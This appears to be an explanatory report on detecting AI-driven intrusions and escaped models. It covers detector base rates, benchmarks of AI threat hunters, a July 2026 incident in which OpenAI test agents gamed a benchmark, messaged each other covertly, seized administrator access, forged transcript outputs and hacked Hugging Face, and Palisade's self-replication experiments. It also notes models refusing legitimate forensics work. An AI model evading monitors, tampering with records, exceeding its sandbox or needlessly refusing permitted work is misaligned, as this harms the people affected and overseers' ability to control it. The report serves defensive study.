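Rare targets create a problem that the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson set out around 2000. Suppose that ten of a million events are malicious, and that a detector has a 99% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. It will flag about ten malicious events and 1,000 innocent ones, so only 1% of its alerts are real. In general, if h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of events that are malicious (the base rate), then

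share of alerts that are real = hb ÷ (hb + f(1 − b))

When b is tiny, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the hit rate. Raising h from 99% to 100% would add a tenth of a true alert, while halving f would remove 500 false alerts. In Axelsson's own example, 20 of a million records belonged to attacks. For two thirds of its alerts to be real, a detector that caught all 20 could wrongly flag at most one in 100,000 innocent records.

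A second AI check can help a lot. The table assumes that each later check keeps 99% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, and that its mistakes are independent of earlier mistakes.

| Stage | Malicious events | Innocent events | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| After a second check | 9.8 | 10 | 50% |
| After a third check | 9.7 | 0.1 | 99% |

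Copies are well suited to this work. If each alert takes six minutes to check, the 1,000 false alerts would take one analyst two and a half working weeks. A thousand copies could finish in six minutes, for about $3,500 at the earlier estimate of $35 an hour.

Shared errors would undo most of this gain. If the second copy repeats the detector's mistake on half of the false alerts, about 505 false alerts remain instead of ten, and less than 2% of all remaining alerts are real.

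Real attacks are very rare, even among security alerts. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a study of a working security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's network, where only 0.01% of network alerts came from real attacks. In the previous section's search for one escaped model among ten million cloud accounts, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10,000 innocent customers.

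A daily limit on false alarms better reflects what a team can handle. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measures how many attacks a system finds before it raises ten false alarms in a day. One of its datasets contains 1.05 billion login events over 58 days, or about 18 million a day. To stay within the limit, a detector that judges every event could wrongly flag only about one in 1.8 million innocent events.

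Defenders can also cut costs by saving their most expensive tool for high-priority cases. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (Sahay, Eapen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a small neural network scores all the traffic for oddness and a second system ranks it. A language model then checks only the high-priority cases against the stored logs. However, the language model never examines anything that the cheaper stages wrongly dismiss.

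### Investigating from a lead

Triage means judging alerts that another system has already raised, while open-ended hunting starts without an alert. Most tests of AI defenders give the agent something to start from.

Agents get the most information to start with in *Boss of the SOC*, a public investigation contest made by the software company Splunk. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gave agents the contest's 31 questions about two attacks on a fictional company. For 23 of them, it also supplied the answers to earlier questions. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) simulated eight attacks on another fictional company and has 589 test questions. Each question supplies an alert and asks for a fact several steps away in the logs. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer can earn part of a point if it contains a fact from one of the steps in between.

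Other tests make the agent work out what to ask. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) hid 74 kinds of attack in the records of simulated companies, which also contained harmless events that looked suspicious. The agent got a single alert and had to find the rest of the attack. Wang, Li and colleagues supplied three leads, two of them unrelated to the attack. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave agents raw Windows logs and no leads.

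| Test | Starting point | Result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kassianik and colleagues | A question, usually with earlier answers | 93.9% of points | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Wu and colleagues | A question and an alert | 0.606 out of 1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Amouyal and colleagues | One alert | 82–88% recall, 61–72% precision | GPT-5.5 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Three leads, two irrelevant | Evidence for 75.5% of provable actions | GPT-6 Astra |
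| Chona and colleagues | No lead | 3.8% of malicious events | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Agents seem to need a good starting point, but the table can't prove this because the tests used different models and scored different things. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is more convincing because it held the models constant. It gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten servers that the researchers had broken into, along with alerts from a security product. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts pointed to but did much worse on parts of the intrusion that had triggered no alert. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4% on detecting problems and planning repairs, and no model fully dealt with any server.

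The highest score in the table is also the least trustworthy, because the contest has been public since 2017 and models may have learned its answers in training. Kassianik and colleagues checked for this by taking away the logs and every other tool, leaving only the questions and the earlier answers. Opus 4.8 still scored 74.8%. Claude Fable 5 scored 19.9% that way and 88.4% when it could search the logs, so its result is much better evidence of real investigative skill.

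These investigations are cheap. Opus 4.8's run cost less than $29 in model use and paid lookups, excluding the log system itself and any analyst time spent checking the answers. Spending more did not reliably improve results. Increasing DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per task raised its score on hacking puzzles from 76.1% to 86.4% but left its investigation score at 73.0%. Doubling the limit again added less than a point.

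Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps attackers more than it helps investigators, who often use it to run more searches after missing the important record. GPT-5.5 was an exception, gaining 6.9 points on investigations from the higher spending limit but only 2.6 on hacking puzzles.

In the LEGION results, the agents' precision was 61–72%, so 28–39% of the addresses, domains and other items they reported as part of an attack were harmless. A defender who blocked all the reported items would cut off legitimate business. When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the number of deceptive harmless events, the precision of one agent design fell only from 69% to 67%.

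Agents had more trouble with attacks that never produce an obviously strange event. In a fraud that diverted invoices through ordinary-looking emails over several weeks, they found 37–76% of the attack's events. When an employee about to resign downloaded files in bulk, they found 50–66%. The second case closely resembles a hidden training run, where the people involved also have valid passwords and permission to use the machines.

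GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in any of these tests, did well at finding evidence but worse at presenting it. It took a median of 8.2 minutes per case and found evidence for more of the provable actions than the older GPT-5.5, which had evidence for 57.9% of them. But GPT-6 Astra's reports cited enough evidence for only 48.2%, leaving out the proof for more than a third of what it had found. An official deciding whether to shut down a data centre would see only the report.

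Several copies might fill each other's gaps. When Wang, Li and colleagues reran cases using only the records from individual computers, the share of provable actions that the reports supported fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But the new reports lacked adequate citations for 35.5% of the actions that the first reports had supported, even though the evidence was still available. They made up for most of this loss by supporting other actions. Combining reports would therefore probably cover more actions than any single report. This is consistent with the evidence on shared errors, since copies can open different records and still misread the same record in the same way.

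### Hunting without a lead

Chona and colleagues' test is the closest to the job AI hunters would do. They mixed recordings of 105 real attack procedures into 26 simulated campaigns, each with 75,000 to 135,000 log records. An AI agent queries the logs and submits the exact time of every event it considers malicious. To pass, it must find at least half of the malicious events under every ATT&CK tactic, which they regard as the minimum for working unsupervised. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for five of the 13 tactics. The other four models, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, reached it for none.

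Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports on a larger round of more than 880 runs with 11 models, and again none passed. Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the malicious events at an average cost of $17.98 per run. GPT-5 found 2.24% for $1.07, and Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% for $0.19. Some models treated the hunt as finished and stopped before using all 50 permitted queries. Unlike an attacker, who can usually tell when a break-in has worked, someone hunting for intruders gets no signal that the job is complete.

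One Opus 4.6 run costs as much as nearly 17 GPT-5 runs, which is a reason to try many copies of the cheaper model. If each GPT-5 run had an independent 2.24% chance of finding any given event, 17 runs would together find about 32% of the events, seven times as many as one Opus run. In practice, the runs would probably keep finding the same easy events, so the total would be lower.

Many copies could also help by removing the need to choose queries. A hundred copies could each read about a thousand records in full. But they would have to share what they found, because a record that looks harmless to one copy may matter only in combination with a record that another copy is reading. They would also judge far more innocent events, so false alarms would again be a problem.

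A score of 3.8% may make the models look worse than they are, because one well-supported malicious event can be enough for a hunter to start a full investigation and discover the intrusion. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) applies this principle in one of its tasks, giving a model credit for an attack if it flags any part of it. Each harmless section that the model flags in an attack-free case counts as a separate false alarm. Opus 4.6 also had a coverage score of 0.46 in the larger round, so it presumably recognised many kinds of attack without identifying most of their events.

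The test's makers also have a commercial interest in the result. Kumar runs Simbian, which sells AI agents for security work and argues that models need extra software around them to keep an investigation on course. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) gives this argument some independent support. It found that models did better when they followed a structured sequence of hunting steps than when they reasoned freely. But too much structure can hurt. In the LEGION tests, agents that chose their own searches clearly outperformed a fixed list of searches written by experts.

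The models in the hunting test are now old, since the results date from April 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* lists Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek 3.2 among the additional models. None of the tests described here, with or without a lead, includes Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.5 when it had leads, so the newest models would probably beat 3.8% comfortably, but it is much less clear whether they would come anywhere near the passing mark.

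### What a fuller test would measure

Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, propose a more realistic test called SOC-bench. It follows the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and has no scores yet. AI agents would do all the work under human supervision, with the incomplete logs and unreliable alerts that a real team has. They would have five connected tasks:

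- detecting that a large attack is under way
- finding what happened to the files
- working out what data the attackers stole
- identifying the attackers and their techniques
- recommending how to contain the damage

Nobody would tell the agents how the tasks depend on one another. In the detection task, they would have to give a verdict at regular intervals, perhaps every 30 minutes, and cite specific records for it. They could also answer that they are uncertain. The regular verdicts would measure how early the agents notice an attack, which matters greatly when the target is copying itself or nearing the end of a training run.

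SOC-bench covers only the period of the attack, so it can't measure how often the agents would report a major attack when none was happening. When real cases are rare, this false-alarm rate largely determines whether an alarm is reliable enough to act on. A better test for AI hunters would include long periods with no attack and let the attackers study the hunters and adapt.

It would also need human participants. The published scores measure models against a complete list of right answers, and a skilled analyst might not find all of them in 50 queries either. Amouyal and colleagues say their comparison with human analysts is still under way. Without one, it is hard to say whether AI has reached human level at threat hunting, or how far short it falls.

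## What the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Unlike an investigator taking a benchmark, who knows that somebody has planted an attack in the logs, nobody at either company knew beforehand that there was an attack to find. Both companies had monitoring tools and staff on call, and both have since published accounts of what they noticed and when.

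### What the agents were after

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from the internet and from other agents. But the agents shared an internal store of software packages called Artifactory, and they discovered they could use it to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

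Many of the agents' tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. But they thought an automatic scorer would read their transcripts (records of their reasoning and actions) and fail them for cheating.

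Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were worried about.

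About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

An agent sent the first message on 12 May, asking any other agent to upload a missing file it needed. OpenAI had four chances to notice that something was wrong.

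| Date | What came to light | Who or what noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Messages between agents and forbidden internet access | An internal team | None that OpenAI has described |
| 27 June | A port sweep of the internal network | A security monitoring tool | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator control of the package store | An alert after the store crashed | Staff rebuilt the store, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
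| 19 July | Suspicious use of the store's access rights | A security monitoring tool | Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

A port sweep systematically checks which services on a network respond, and intruders often use one to look for a way in. The responders on 27 June traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also recognised that its agents were using the package store to pass messages and reach other machines. The agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before, and they kept it for another eight days.

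Staff discovered this on 5 July only because the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. An intruder that used it less might have kept control for much longer. OpenAI took the store offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used. The tests resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC agents were on the public internet again.

The alert of 19 July was about OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face's. Agents running on a different unreleased model had found keys that the earlier agents left behind, and were using them to take over parts of OpenAI's systems. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the runs, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool's sensors.

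OpenAI made the connection the next day, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Three days earlier, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely, 23 days after the port-sweep alert and about eight weeks after the internal team's observation.

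In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring systems were inadequate. That is fair for 8 to 13 July, when agents attacked another company for days without OpenAI noticing, but less fair for 27 June, when the monitoring tool raised the alarm and people decided to continue.

### Five days at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days. By OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted data from one of Hugging Face's production servers early on 11 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's technical report by the IT company noze, puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. The agents were therefore inside for about 58 hours.

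That is quick compared with the 11-day median dwell time Mandiant reported for 2024, but these agents worked much faster than most human intruders. They went from running code in a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. On 11 July alone, Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions, more than five a minute.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with the discovery. The company uses language models to separate real security signals from everyday noise, and connecting several of those signals exposed the intrusion. According to noze, however, several tools produced signals, but the alert's severity rating stayed too low and nobody connected them while the attack was under way. Both accounts could be true if the AI connected the signals but the resulting alert was not rated severe enough to page anyone promptly.

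The weekend of 11 and 12 July probably made this worse. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a severe alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day. AI copies can read logs all weekend, but if they give a correct finding a low priority, it may still wait until Monday.

The attack shrank mainly because a large share of the agents stopped running before Hugging Face cut off their access. METR found that they stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and that they included all eleven agents it identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended those runs, but they do not know what it was. Hugging Face still recorded about 5,000 actions on 12 and 13 July, so cutting access did matter because it ended the remaining activity.

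### Reconstructing the attack with AI

Hugging Face then had to explain about 17,600 recorded actions. Most had failed, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, but the company still had to identify the ones that had succeeded. One analyst spending six minutes on each action would need 44 working weeks to read them all. Within hours, AI agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys, which Hugging Face says would usually take days. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face engineers' warning that AI attackers increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret."

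Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of this work. Their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one, because both submit the same malicious commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights. Running it on its own computers also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters. Before an attack happens, defenders who plan to rely on AI hunters need to arrange access to a model that will do this work.

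Some of the evidence was also hard to recognise. The agents had encoded much of what they sent, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Using more copies to run the same search would not have found any more. GLM-5.2 contributed skill as well as reading speed by helping Hugging Face work out the encoding, after which the company recovered four times as many secrets.

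METR's investigation was a harder test of AI investigators. Three people had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The work used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

METR says it could not have done the work in the available time without AI. It also thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's mistakes. One copy overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The copies often accepted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. For example, one described an agent's submission of malicious code to Hugging Face without making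 clear that the agent had labelled it misleadingly.

The copies also missed falsified evidence. Some agents had learned to make their transcripts show false outputs, so that an agent appeared to run one command when it had run another. METR's first search for deception missed this. A later search specifically for tampering found false outputs in at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the total, but missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways.

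All the known examples of tampering were small, obvious tests. In one, an agent gave a command to print the word REAL, but the transcript shows SPOOFTEST. More ambitious tampering would be harder to find, so METR cannot rule it out.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false outputs in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may mean that its monitors could still see what the agents did to produce the false outputs, since METR found those steps in the transcripts too. Even so, an investigator who relied on the outputs alone could be fooled. It would be safer to compare the outputs with records that the agents cannot alter, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

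### Would an AI monitor have caught the agents earlier?

OpenAI had an AI reviewer that might have caught the agents, but did not use it on these tests. The reviewer is a second model in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, that can check risky actions before they run and either block them or ask the user. OpenAI later tried it on a set of runs from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

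These results are encouraging, but OpenAI describes the reviewer experiments as preliminary. It tested runs that it already knew contained dangerous actions, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

False alarms would have been less of a problem here than in most threat hunting, because misbehaviour was common. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 30,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 4% of them. A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 1,080 of those 1,200, along with 288 innocent agents. About 79% of its alerts would be real, compared with 1% in the earlier threat-hunting example.

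An extra day's warning would have been useful, but OpenAI's staff already had a port-sweep alert two weeks before the breach, and the agents' administrator control was discovered six days before it. If a monitor had paged the same people on 9 July, they might have responded the same way, although a transcript of agents openly discussing cheating would have been harder to dismiss than a network scan.

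The agents were unusually open in their reasoning. They went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions, but they wrote out their plans to cheat in plain language. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks but very rarely about deceiving people. The clearest examples of deceiving people were the harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious files and code at Hugging Face. A monitor that reads chains of thought would probably do worse against agents that were trying to hide from their developer.

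None of the agents alerted a person, either. Secret projects run by people sometimes come to light because a staff member objects, and a group of 1,200 people would include many potential informants. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered reporting what was going on. One noticed a serious breach but reasoned that it had no user to tell. Developers could address that by giving agents a way to report problems, though nobody knows whether these agents would have used it.

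### Which of the five links failed

OpenAI's main problem was reviewing the signals it had already gathered. Its tools detected the port sweep and the trouble at the package store, and the transcripts recorded most of the rest. But OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on its employees' use of coding agents, so it largely missed what the agents in research tests were writing. When it later reviewed millions of past runs, it found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model. AI copies would have helped most by reading the transcripts at the time.

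Sifting partly failed at both companies. OpenAI's alarms missed the attack on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's system detected the attack but did not mark it as urgent.

OpenAI's worst failures were in judging the case and deciding to act. The responders on 27 June described the agents' activity accurately but still concluded that it could continue. OpenAI has not explained why. One likely reason is that agents are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, so a port sweep that would be alarming elsewhere could look like part of the task.

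The same assumption may have weakened the response to other warnings. If each of the three warnings before the breach had an independent 50% chance of leading to a lasting halt, the chance of all three failing would be only one in eight. But one company interpreted all three, probably with similar expectations each time, which would make them more likely to fail together. The company also did not share what it learned widely enough. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board that responders had identified on 27 June.

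More or faster copies would have made little difference on 27 June, because the staff already had the finding and needed a different rule for acting on it. OpenAI now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, staff should have paused the run two weeks before the breach if the monitoring tool rated the port sweep as severe. The rule does not settle who can order a shutdown when colleagues or other organisations object.

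This assessment of OpenAI's staff relies mainly on OpenAI's own account. The company limited the outside investigation to seven questions about the agents and to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts it supplied date from 7 July or later. The questions did not cover the decision of 27 June, although it falls within the investigation's date range. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his summary of the joint report, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the report's scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and how OpenAI conducted its own investigation.

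OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the joint report. METR says it took no payment and that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. But METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing choices.

Stopping the agents took several attempts. Repairs in early July closed one route, but the agents soon found others. Keys left behind let a different model regain control on 19 July. On 20 July, responders removed 22 model-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages.

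All this was easier than stopping an escaped model would be. The agents ran commands on other companies' machines, but the models themselves stayed on OpenAI's computers, where staff could end the runs. Even so, OpenAI did not report until 23 July that it had shut down the research model's whole family, and six days later it found another version still running.

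## Finding escaped models

Before anyone can switch off an escaped model, somebody has to find the computers it is running on.

### What had happened by December 2026

People use "escape" for several events that differ in how hard they are to undo. A model breaks in when it enters somebody else's system without permission, and it breaks out when it gets past the limits of its test environment. In both cases the model usually stays on its developer's computers, so the developer can still stop it. In a full escape, the model's weights run on computers other than the developer's. A model might also run unmonitored inside the developer's data centre. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* treats this case separately from a copy running outside.

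Full escape and infiltration from the inside were still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October 2026, and nobody appears to have reported a confirmed case of either by early December.

Models from several companies have broken into other people's systems. Willison (2026) notes that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, which was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Landymore reports another breakout besides the Hugging Face case in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. A preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos got out of its isolated test environment, reached the internet and sent a message to a researcher's phone. In two of the cases that Simonnet reviews in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, the agents didn't need to break out because somebody had left their internet access open.

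An incident at a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba came closer to a model running unnoticed inside its developer. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) gives a second-hand account of an agent that mined cryptocurrency on the servers used to train it and opened a connection to an outside computer. The agent was using the developer's chips for something nobody had approved, though it was not a hidden copy, since the team had started it. The team found out only because its network security tools raised a burst of alerts, which it first took for an ordinary intrusion.

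Some developers did not notice their own incidents. Simonnet, who works for a security vendor, writes that Anthropic's and Meta's cases surfaced through a later review of 141,000 test runs and a notice from a testing partner. One person spending six minutes on each run would need about seven years to review them all. At that pace, a thousand AI copies could do it in 14 hours, for roughly $490,000 at $35 an hour per copy. More AI labour helps with this kind of review because the developer already holds every record.

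### Palisade's replication experiments

Perhaps no model has fully escaped, but models can carry out the technical steps in a laboratory. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the safety group Palisade Research, tested whether an agent could break into another machine and set up a working model there.

Each run used two isolated environments on a server with suitable chips. One held the agent and a set of weights, and the other a website with a single planted weakness. The agent had to find the weakness, extract login details, take full control of the target, copy the weights and supporting software across, and start the new model. A run succeeded if the new model answered requests. The open-weight models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed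 Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model | What it copied | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

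These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time, but its refusals were inconsistent, and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals through further training.

Setting up the new model was often harder than breaking in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in every run but rarely got a copy working. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, usually managed both.

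The copies could also replicate themselves. When Air and colleagues gave a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B a new target, it copied itself there in 9% of runs, and the resulting copies did the same in 6%. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It received one instruction at the start and finished in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

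But the targets were easy. They had no firewall or intrusion detection, they stored login details where a website rarely would, and the instruction named the machine to attack. Landymore quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compares such test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly also thinks that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new victim would be far too noticeable.

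That objection is strong for an ordinary office network but weaker for the machines an escaped model would need. Those machines must have powerful chips, so they mostly belong to people who work with AI, and Air and colleagues point out that large model transfers are routine on such machines. In some runs the agent downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them between the two machines. Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find suitable servers that are both reachable and vulnerable, which they think would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

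How fast hunters must work depends on that obstacle. The number of copies grows if each copy makes more than one new copy before someone removes it. Air and colleagues report that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If every attempt takes an hour, a model with a 33% success rate makes a new copy about every three hours, and one with a 6% rate about every 17 hours. Hunters would then have to remove copies within hours, which human teams rarely do. But if only one server in a hundred is suitable, and attempts on the others also take an hour, the same models would need about 13 and 69 days per new copy. Removing each copy within ten days would then shrink the population. Failed attempts would probably take less than an hour, so hunters would have less time than these figures suggest.

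The experiments measured whether models can replicate themselves, not how often they try it unprompted. Air and colleagues cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, with no spontaneous attempts. A person could also start a replicating model on purpose, and searchers would have to find it in much the same way.

### What a self-running model needs, and the traces it leaves

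A model that runs itself needs its weights, chips, money and continued access to its computers. It could replace some of these with others, for example by hacking into chips it cannot afford to rent, but each choice leaves some trace.

| Need | Possible trace | Who may hold the record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A request for access, or a very large outgoing transfer | Developer, network operator |
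| Chips | A new customer with steady use, or unexplained load on hacked machines | Cloud provider, owner of the machines |
| Money | Income from work or fraud, then regular payments for computing | Bank, payment company, cryptocurrency exchange |
| Continued access | Logins with stolen passwords, and connections between copies | Developer, hacked organisation, network operator |

A model's weights need to leave the developer only once for it to escape. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in 16 minutes. If nobody notices the transfer and the developer deletes its logs after a month, that evidence is gone. Guarding the weights is therefore more reliable than searching for the transfer afterwards. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to the weights.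 In May 2026, Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

An escaped model that uses and pays for chips leaves new traces every hour or every month, so hunters get repeated chances to find it. Money may also be a barrier for a model that starts with none. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to earn as much as it could. It made nothing in any of its four runs. Newer models may do better, and fraud may bring in more than honest work, but victims' complaints to their banks could give hunters another lead.

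An escaped model pays nothing to run on a hacked machine, but the owner may notice that the chips are busy at night. Air and colleagues add two other signs: unfamiliar software for running models, and scans of the surrounding network. All of these can have innocent causes. The copies in their experiments also varied in how they transferred the weights and arranged their files, so a detection rule that matched one exact pattern would miss many of them.

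### How many copies before somebody notices

The size of the operation largely determines whether these traces stand out. Air and colleagues estimate that renting an Nvidia A100, an older chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B by itself, costs $1–2 an hour, and renting two H100s costs $5–8 an hour. The table applies these prices to a 730-hour month, assuming 18 H100s per copy of a leading model, the upper estimate based on Fable 5.2's price.

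| Copies | Small model: chips | Small model: monthly bill | Leading model: chips | Leading model: monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | $7,300–14,600 | 180 | $330,000–530,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $0.7–1.5 million | 18,000 | $33–53 million |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | $73–146 million | 1.8 million | $3.3–5.3 billion |

Ten copies of a small model would fit in two standard servers and look like an ordinary start-up's workload. Neither the bill nor the electricity use would attract attention.

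A hundred thousand copies of a leading model would be impossible to hide. They would need about 12% of the computing power that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. On H100s, which each draw about 1.3 kilowatts including their share of the server, the copies would use 2.3 gigawatts, more than two large nuclear reactors produce.

Whether a mid-sized operation stands out depends on how its chips are divided among accounts. A single customer probably becomes conspicuous between several hundred and a few thousand chips, when the provider has to reserve hardware and someone negotiates a contract. A thousand copies of a small model would reach that size under one account. If they were spread over a hundred accounts with different providers, each group of ten would look like a start-up.

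Spreading across a hundred accounts gives hunters more chances to find one, though. If each account has an independent 1% chance of being discovered per month, there is a 63% chance that hunters find at least one within a month. If the accounts share something, such as a payment card or a server they all contact, one discovery may expose the rest. Otherwise the hunters still have 99 to find. AI copies could compare millions of payments and connections to find such links, but only if the providers and banks let them see the records together.

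Escaped copies that shared chips would need fewer of them but would be easier to find. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported in 2025, 100,000 copies could run on about 9,300 chips, far fewer than the table shows. But DeepSeek achieved that by using large groups of closely connected chips to serve many requests, which a model scattered over hacked machines could not do.

### From hidden clusters to rogue deployments

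In 2024, METR argued that authorities would struggle to find and shut down clusters of chips that rogue agents kept hidden. This was a forecast that depended on agents being good at keeping secrets, and nobody had yet shown an AI copying itself across several machines by hacking them. Air and colleagues credit METR's work that year with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat.

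Two years later METR examined real agents, though in a different setting. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR assessed whether those models could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own although nobody has approved this or knows about it. It judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it very robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

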